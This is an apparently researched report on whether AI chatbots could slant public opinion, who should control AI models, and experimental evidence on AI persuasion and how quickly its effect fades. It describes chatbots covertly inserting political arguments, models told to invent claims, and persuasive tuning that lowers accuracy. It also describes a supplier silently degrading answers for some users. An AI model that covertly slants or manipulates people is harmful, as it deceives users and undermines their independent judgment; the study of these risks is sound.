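Velez and colleagues found signs that hidden persuasion could hurt a chatbot commercially. Participants exposed to the persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so their usage is weak evidence of whether paying customers would leave.

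### From concentration to catastrophe

Even if a few suppliers could slant many answers, a lasting disaster would not necessarily follow. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine arguments that AI could cause extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. They say such an argument must explain why people fail to intervene and why they can't recover afterward. Showing that people hand decisions to AI is not enough, because they may still be able to take those decisions back.

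The same test is useful for slanted chatbots, although it comes from work on a much broader subject. A supplier would have to slant its answers, reach enough people and change a public decision. Auditors, rivals, journalists, courts and voters would then all have to fail to undo the damage. Evidence that a model is persuasive supports only one of these steps.

The skeptics' case is weakest where a winner can disable these corrections. If a slanted chatbot helped elect a government that then took control of the courts and the press, the next election might not correct this. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect most fears about AI and public opinion to prove exaggerated. They make an exception for states that control AI development, which could build their preferred account of events into the models. Competition offers little protection against a government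 that controls AI suppliers, because it can often silence rivals and journalists too.

### Whether chatbots could leave voters better informed

Some skeptics think persuasive AI could be good for democracy. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who calls it "good news for human reasonableness" that AI persuades people with facts. If persuasion needs evidence, it should be harder to convince people of claims that have little evidence.

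*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers some support for this view. It compares changes of opinion after 4,088 conversations with six AI models with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which people study and discuss an issue before giving their views. The two sets of changes were correlated, including within groups defined by political party. If talking to a chatbot has roughly the same effect as careful discussion, it may well be a better influence than attack ads. But the result applies only to those six models, and a supplier can make its next model behave differently.

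Facts also protect people less than Stafford's argument suggests. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warns that models can make misleading or invented arguments when someone instructs them to. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* describes an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

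Whether voters gain also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Simon and Altay note that even a chatbot that made only minor mistakes could do harm by taking time away from more trustworthy news.

### What would prove the skeptics wrong

| Skeptics' claim | About people or markets? | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People resist messages that conflict with their beliefs | People | Slanted answers in everyday use cause large, lasting changes of view among people who started out opposed |
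| Too few people discuss politics with chatbots at length | People | Usage records show that many undecided voters have long political conversations before an election |
| Rival messages cancel out | Markets | The most popular chatbots slant the same way and public opinion moves with them |
| A supplier caught slanting loses users | Markets | Users stay for years after learning of a slant, although equally good alternatives exist |
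| Society can correct a slant in time | Both, and public institutions | A known slant changes a major decision, and rivals, courts and voters can't reverse it |
| Chatbots leave voters better informed | People | Voters whom researchers randomly assign to use a chatbot end up knowing less than those who follow an ordinary campaign |

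## Three answers to who should control AI models

People who agree about how much harm a slanted chatbot might do can still disagree about who should control it. Some want a few developers to keep the strongest models, under supervision. Others want to spread control through models that anyone can download, models built with public money, or votes by the people AI affects. Still others want to leave models with private suppliers and protect those suppliers from the government. Many of the arguments on all sides come from debates about hacking, weapons and wealth, and they don't always apply to influence over opinion.

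### A few supervised developers

The first argument for limiting access is that models can be misused, since one that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. It gave the model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems first. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that in June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. When users ask Fable 5 about certain risky topics in hacking or biology, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also working on a program to decide who gets the less restricted version.

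A supplier that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can stop misuse by watching for suspicious requests, updating its safeguards, cutting off a customer or withdrawing the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the supplier loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can remove the safeguards, retrain the copy and pass it on, and the supplier may never know. The paper proposes withholding only the most capable models from public download, because releasing the weights of less capable models has real benefits.

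Worries about persuasion were part of this argument from early on. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards, in stages. OpenAI's policy director at the time said that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI.

Limits on access leave developers holding the strongest models, so someone has to watch the developers. Governments have started to do this in different ways. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary program that lets the government see certain models up to 30 days before release. The threshold for choosing those models is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether officials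 apply it fairly.

Restricting access to AI models protects less against slanted answers than against hacking. It may keep a foreign intelligence agency from using the best model for a propaganda campaign. But the supplier still has both the model and its audience, and it can use its power to update safeguards at any moment to change what users read. Supervisors who test whether models help with weapons won't necessarily check for political slant.

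Critics object that restriction creates the concentration of power that people fear, and the launch of Fable 5 gave them a good example. Anthropic had also restricted requests that looked like attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. It notified users when questions about hacking or biology switched them to the weaker model, but not when their requests set off this other safeguard. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days after the launch. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

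In this episode, which concerned research, a supplier quietly gave some users worse answers for a reason that mixed safety with commercial interest. The episode is relevant to slant because a political rule added in the same way would look much the same from the outside.

Restriction may also not work for long. Stimson cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and would rather put the effort into repairing software and making systems harder to attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction can reduce how much authorities see without reducing the danger in proportion. For example, a Chinese company built a strong open-weight model despite severe limits on the chips it could buy.

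Supporters can reply that a delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it, and even Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. On concentration, RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for different levels of access but wants published criteria for each level and a way for people to challenge their exclusion. These measures would make it harder for a company to shut out its critics or rivals, but they wouldn't require it to show the system prompt to the people who do get access.

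The disagreement is sharper over proposals to merge the leading Western projects into one. The research group Forethought has examined merging projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that a merger would be bad because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. But another of its papers, *AGI and World Government*, considers the possibility that the first project to succeed will grow into a world government whatever anyone intends. If so, the project would be better led by a coalition of democracies, under rules that expire on a set date, than by a company or a single country.

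### Many hands

People who want to spread control usually start with open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the main benefits as more competition, access for poorer countries, and more people with influence over how AI develops. It adds that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model.

Open weights also help people worried about slant, because a downloaded file doesn't change. The supplier can't edit it the week before an election, and researchers in different countries can test exactly the same model as often as they like. This provides something close to the public copy that ordinary chatbot answers lack. The advantage disappears if people use the model through someone else's website, because the host can add its own system prompt.

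People can also retrain an open-weight model that they consider slanted. In *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (2025), the machine learning engineer Oriane Peter gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that reportedly follows government censorship guidelines. The American company Perplexity retrained it to remove the censorship shortly after its release. Peter also notes that newer methods make such retraining much cheaper, so a group of doctors, for example, could run its own model to answer questions about vaccines.

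One of three main objections to relying on open weights is that nobody can recall them. In OpenAI's tests before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore suggests that developers decide case by case, releasing models under the right conditions and withholding them when there is a credible threat of misuse. Being unable to recall a model seems less serious for slant than for weapons. One person with a dangerous biology model might kill many people, but a slanted model has little effect on public opinion until somebody persuades many people to use it.

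Another objection is that weights are of little use without computing power. A laptop can run a small model, but serving millions of people takes data centers. Training a competitive model from scratch is harder still. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, explains why with a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022. A model's average error in predicting text is roughly

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

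where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can predict language perfectly. Halving the part that depends on the model's size takes about 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the part that depends on data takes about 12 times as much text. The computing needed for training grows roughly with *N* times *D*, so cutting the avoidable error in half takes about 90 times as much. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, concludes that this race for scale has made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete.

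Konwinski would do part of this through a shared research center, funded by governments, charities and companies, where scientists could work on the strongest models without joining a private lab. Even a well-funded center would have less money than the largest companies, and Konwinski hopes this would push its researchers toward ideas that those companies overlook.

Finally, a downloaded model retains its maker's slant. Peter acknowledges that the original training data shapes much of what a model writes, and that retraining can only partly change this. A group that removes the obvious refusals may not notice a subtler slant in which facts the model tends to mention.

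#### What a public model looks like so far

Apertus, a Swiss model, is a good test of whether public funding can help. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Unlike most makers of open-weight models, they publish the training code and information about the data as well as the weights. Anyone may use the model commercially.

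By September, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside organizations or projects using it and more than 100 modified versions. The supercomputing center CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and that the Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for other current models.

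Apertus is much weaker than the leading chatbots. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it for clients, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested version 1.5 for answering residents' questions, found it improved but still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources. One of the project's leaders says it isn't meant to compete with the best private models. Apertus also uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, and some people question whether that is the best use of it.

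Apertus shows that public institutions can build a useful model that outsiders can examine. But its 70 known deployments are a tiny number next to the audiences of ChatGPT and Gemini, and it doesn't protect voters who never use it. Public funding also doesn't remove bias. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that when a journalist asked Apertus to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. The model's openness makes it easier to look for the source of that assumption in the training data.

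The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go much further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose splitting each company in two if it fails financially. Congress would oversee model development, as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional public bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. The models would never promote brands for money. Schneier and Sanders think the companies could fail because each new model loses its value within months and competitors give similar ones away. But both companies filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, so they may never fail in this way.

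#### Votes on what AI is for

Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) makes a broader case for democratic control. AI systems maximize some measurable goal, such as clicks on ads or good ratings from reviewers. Most disputes about AI are therefore between people who disagree over what the goals should be, rather than about machines that fail to reach them. In practice, the goals are chosen by whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls "the means of prediction". Kasy thinks owners' values enter chatbots most directly in post-training.

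Letting people control their own data would not solve this. Suppose some patients agree to share their health records, and an insurer uses the records to learn which signs predict an expensive disease. It can then refuse to cover anyone with those signs, including people who shared nothing. Kasy argues that people have to make decisions about data together, because one person's data affects how companies treat others.

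Kasy favors two methods that rely less on professional politicians. In *sortition*, officials pick a representative group of people at random, as for a jury, and the group studies a question and decides it. In *liquid democracy*, everyone may vote on each question or hand their vote to somebody they trust. A random panel could decide, for example, whether a chatbot may tell a voter like Taylor which candidate to choose. Its members would not need to understand neural networks. The MIT economist David Autor, who reviewed the book favorably, compares this to voting on who has the right of way at a crosswalk, which people can do without being automotive engineers.

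Autor (2026) also takes up the objection that nobody asks for democratic control of breakfast cereal, because people who dislike a cereal just don't buy it. Kasy responds by comparing AI to the enclosure of common land in England, which made farming more productive but enriched large landowners at the expense of small farmers. AI companies similarly built private products from writing and pictures that millions of people had put online without expecting this use. That is a reason to share the profits and the decisions, but it doesn't show that voters would choose fairer answers than companies do.

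Autor expects some readers to scoff at the proposal because of the state of Western democracies. A majority could vote for answers that flatter it, and politicians who control a chatbot have an interest in what it tells voters about them. Members of a random panel have less of a conflict of interest because they aren't running for office. But someone still has to choose what the panel reads and make the supplier obey, and if the chatbot has users in a hundred countries, someone also has to decide whose citizens sit on the panel.

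### Private suppliers protected from the state

People who oppose government control think the government is more dangerous than any one company because it can give orders to all of them. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competing models with different perspectives protect the public against concentrated power. If the government owned AI companies or held large stakes in them, decisions about what a model may say would become political.

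The formula for media power in the section on self-government shows why control over every supplier matters so much. Suppose five suppliers each have 8% of the public's attention. In the worst case, one supplier could wipe out a lead of about 9 points (0.08/0.92), while a government that made all five slant the same way would have 40% of attention and could wipe out a lead of about 67 points (0.40/0.60). The danger would be the same if one supplier bought the other four, so the argument applies to monopolies as well as government control.

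Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in major AI companies, and President Trump said in June 2026 that the two of them "aren't that far apart" on the economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to both men's ideas as routes to state control. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warns that a stake would give the government "a backdoor remote control over the outputs". NetChoice has a commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. R Street reports that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

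Public money doesn't always bring this much power over private companies. Schneier and Sanders also distinguish between taking a share of existing companies and building a public model alongside them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they urged Senator Bernie Sanders to consider the second approach, along with a tax on energy. A government that runs one model among several can control that model's answers, but not those of the others.

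A government can put pressure on a company without owning it. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that state control tends to begin not only with equity stakes but also with subsidies, purchases and export controls. Anthropic has already experienced two of these. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On March 4, 2026, the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that designation (Rosen, 2026).

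On June 12, after Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found the order so hard to follow that it cut off every customer. It released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, so the order did not keep the company's best public models off the market permanently.

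The two disputes show how much an administration can hurt a supplier within days, though neither was about slanted answers. A company that has just been through this might be more willing to soften its chatbot's answers about the president. RUSI makes a similar point about access, noting that a company in this position has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request.

The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that Anthropic helped bring this on itself. AI companies spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim to control the technology than a private company does. Limiting AI to a few supervised developers for fear of misuse can therefore end with those developers taking orders from the state.

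The main objection to keeping the government out is that it leaves the models' owners unchecked. Even Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny", as quoted by Axios. The companies' charters are supposed to provide some check, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone believes the charters work as written.

R Street replies that owners would still face competition, taxes and the laws that apply to every business. Laws against fraud could deal with a chatbot that lies about a product, but they would probably not cover one that tells only the truth and leaves out whatever helps one party. To counter that kind of slant, this view relies mostly on there being enough rival suppliers. Governments have some role in that too, since somebody has to stop the largest suppliers from buying the others.

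### Using, altering and inspecting

Control of an AI model involves three separate questions: who may use it, who may alter it, and who may inspect it. People debating control often treat these as one question. *Using* a model means asking it questions or building products on it. *Altering* it means changing the weights, the system prompt or the filters. *Inspecting* it means examining what shapes its answers, including the training data and the instructions to reviewers, and testing it freely.

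People can have one of these powers without the others. Someone with a ChatGPT account can use the model but can't alter its weights or read everything that shapes its answers. Someone who downloads Alibaba's Qwen can use and alter it but may not be able to find out what data it was trained on. With Apertus, the same person could do all three. A regulator might be allowed to inspect a model but have no say in its answers.

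| | A few supervised developers | Many hands | Private suppliers protected from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Everyone gets weaker or more restricted models; approved groups get the strongest | Anyone who can download and run it, or reach a public service | Any customer the supplier accepts |
| Who may alter it? | The developer, within limits that supervisors set | Anyone, for open weights; public bodies or citizens' panels, for shared models | The supplier, and customers to whom it gives permission |
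| Who may inspect it? | Regulators and approved testers | Anyone, if the maker also publishes the data and code | Outsiders can test the product; the supplier decides what else to show |

Separating the questions reduces some of the disagreement. The danger that someone will use a model to build a weapon is a reason to limit its use and alteration, but not to hide the system prompt from auditors. The fear that politicians will rewrite a chatbot's answers is a reason to keep them from altering it, but independent inspectors could still examine it.

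Inspection still causes conflict, because an inspector who finds a problem may want to act on it. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also a regulator. Inspectors who could publish their findings but not order changes might meet less resistance, but they would have to rely on customers, courts or public embarrassment to get a model's slant corrected.

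## How far a conversation with AI changes people's views, and for how long

Who controls an AI model matters more if the model can change people's minds. In most experiments on this, the model openly argues for one side. One such conversation changes people's views more than a campaign ad does, but most of the effect disappears within months.

### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their methods before collecting data, so they couldn't simply pick the most striking result afterward. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Software assigned the partners at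 random, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

The researchers instructed the AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to argue from facts and evidence. They recruited four kinds of human opponents and gave most of them a lot of help. The debaters chose the ten topics, and the best performers in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

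| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Online survey workers with no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
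| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI's own persuasive effect was just under 13 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI models. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

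The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. After a conversation with Claude or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

These were text conversations between strangers, a format that suits AI, whereas canvassers usually work face to face. The researchers had also disabled pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. AI might do worse when compared with a canvasser on a doorstep, or with a friend whose judgment the voter already trusts.

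### Why the AI models won

The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To test whether speed and length explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and kept their messages to about the same length as the debaters'.

The researchers also invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. A tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose only slightly, to 9.7 points. AI at full speed still beat them by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the coached debaters and the slowed AI was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either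 way.

At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. But the slowdown changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once. The results show that AI's lead depended on producing a lot of text quickly, but not whether people weighed the facts or took a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

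Accurate and inaccurate claims went with about equally large changes of view. In an earlier set of experiments that tested this more directly, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to make up information. It made more false claims than a model with ordinary fact-heavy instructions, but it was no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to make a model neither more nor less persuasive, so a model that runs short of true arguments can continue with false ones.

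Other researchers have found less support for the idea that facts are what persuade people. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in 2025. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. In 4,790 of the study's conversations, using more named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people's views moved, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was strongly related to it.

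Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate how prominent the evidence was, while the other team counted claims. Chen and colleagues also didn't assign these tactics at random, so the model may have suggested more actions to people who were already changing their minds. The number of claims explains the results of the contest between AI and humans well, but it probably doesn't explain persuasion in general.

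### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. The experiments are the largest on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Differences in post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained differently, and that the researchers took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

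For their own post-training, the researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models. The effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

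The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those told to focus on facts.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also used details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interactive messages either, whereas in the 2025 British experiments a conversation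 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

A supplier can easily make the changes that have the largest effects, because it controls both post-training and the system prompt. But the result for the small model shows that people with far less money can also build a persuasive chatbot, though they would still have to get people to talk to it.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with more errors. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

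### Candidates and campaign ads

Voters usually know less about a policy than about a presidential candidate, so their views on the policy are easier to change. Hause Lin, the Cornell professor David Rand and others tested whether chatbots could change views of candidates, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of ads tested in the two previous presidential elections.

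Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from ads. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents by up to 10 points. A chatbot arguing for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a less partisan question, raised support among skeptics by nearly 15 points, PsyPost reports. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by more than half. This fits the British results better than those of Chen and colleagues.

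The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their views anyway (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly about universal basic income. Participants rated it as far more biased than a chatbot discussing autumn, but it still changed their views, so recognizing a persuader is only a partial defense. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the chatbots in the election experiments got more facts wrong when they argued for right-wing positions.

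Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign ads in the same experiment, which is fairer than borrowing figures for ads from older studies. Across two experiments, they used seven models from four suppliers and measured the share of people who supported a policy. In the first experiment, a chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state college tuition raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad. A chatbot arguing against a $15 minimum wage shifted support by about 14 points. A technical fault left the matching ad blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 6 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment.

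Claude was the most persuasive model overall and Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the video ads. The ads lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges and about 600 words from the chatbot, so some of AI's advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

### How quickly the effect fades

Several teams have measured participants' views again some time after the conversation. Their experiments covered different questions in different countries, so the figures give only a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades.

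| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of social media, United States | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Presidential candidates, United States | 1 month | About a third |
| Many policy issues, Britain | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Ten British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |

The first row comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid users of their chatbot to discuss social media with it while it argued the positive side. The figure for presidential candidates comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

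The last row shows the longest follow-up of persuasive AI conversations so far. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the people in their first three experiments. AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous when they received another £1.

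The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If it had kept shrinking to about 40% of its size each month, as it did in the first month, less than 0.2 points would have remained after five months. Instead, 1.9 points remained, which suggests that a few people changed their minds for good or that most people kept a very small part of the change. This also makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would remember to do so months later. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, and the lower end of the range is close to zero.

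### From opinion points to votes

If some share of American adults each had one conversation like those in the British experiments, and every chatbot argued for the same side, the average shift across all adults would be the persuasive effect multiplied by that share. The rows below use Pew's figures of 3% for help choosing a candidate and 8% for any election information, and the highest estimate, 40%.

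| Share of adults who have the conversation | Right afterward (12.9 points) | After a month (about 5 points) | After 5 to 10 months (1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 8% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The effect on an election depends almost as much on when the conversations happen as on how many people have them. A conversation the night before could have nearly its full effect on the vote, while one several months earlier would have lost most of its effect by election day.

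How many votes a shift in opinion changes depends on how many people start near the middle. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale of support for a proposal still opposes it, while someone who moves from 49 to 51 may switch sides. Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States changed their voting intention, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV. Opinion shifted by about 4 points in the United States and up to 10 points in the other two countries, so each point corresponded very roughly to one voter in a hundred changing their intention.

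At that rate, the 0.15 points in the middle row would change about 9,000 votes in an electorate of six million. That would have been more than enough to decide Florida in 2000, but few elections are that close. For a presidential race, 9,000 is probably too high, because the starting effect was 3.9 points, not 12.9. If that smaller effect faded at the same rate, fewer than 3,000 votes would change.

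On a less familiar issue, the same shift in opinion can change more votes. When Velez and colleagues tested an open conversation about universal basic income, a change in opinion of about 12 points on a 100-point scale produced a shift of 21 percentage points on a ballot question. Local ballot measures may be more exposed to AI persuasion than contests between famous candidates.

People's opinions are also a poor predictor of what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

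The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Fact-heavy arguments were among the best ways to change opinions but were the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act was more effective at getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

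A chatbot could therefore affect an election without changing anyone's mind, by getting one side's supporters to vote. The calculations above leave out this effect. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, though, and no experiment has yet shown that a persuasive chatbot can increase turnout. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a neutral chatbot called BallotBot around California's referendums in November 2024. Voters who used it did better on detailed questions about the ballot measures than those who used an ordinary online voter guide. It had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted.

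### What repeated conversations might do

The calculation assumes one conversation per person, but people return to chatbots every week. If each conversation had its own lasting effect of 1.9 points, ten would add up to 19 points. If later conversations only renewed the effect of the first, the total would be back to about 1.9 points several months after the last one. People might also get tired of the subject or come to distrust the chatbot.

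Nobody has tested a long series of open arguments. The closest evidence is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into everyday conversations. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, 0.06 among those whose conversations did so in the last week, and 0.03 overall. This pattern is consistent with the effect of each mention fading quickly, but people who happened to talk about money or work that week may have differed from the others in other ways.

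Those arguments were brief asides, so they don't show what ten long conversations would do. But a chatbot may influence voters even if its effects don't accumulate. If someone talks to it about politics regularly until election day, the effect of the most recent conversation will have had little time to fade.

### What paid conversations can't show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Such experiments are good at measuring what happens once a conversation begins, but they reveal very little about how often people would start one, or stay in it for 14 minutes, without being paid. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude during the last week of September 2026.

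People who sign up for online surveys may also be easier to persuade. In a test by Velez and colleagues, an open conversation about basic income shifted survey workers' views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. In their main experiment, with registered voters who had used the chatbot for months, the shift was 0.36. The difference could come from the people, the models or the setting, but it is a reason to treat 13 points as a high estimate for the general public.

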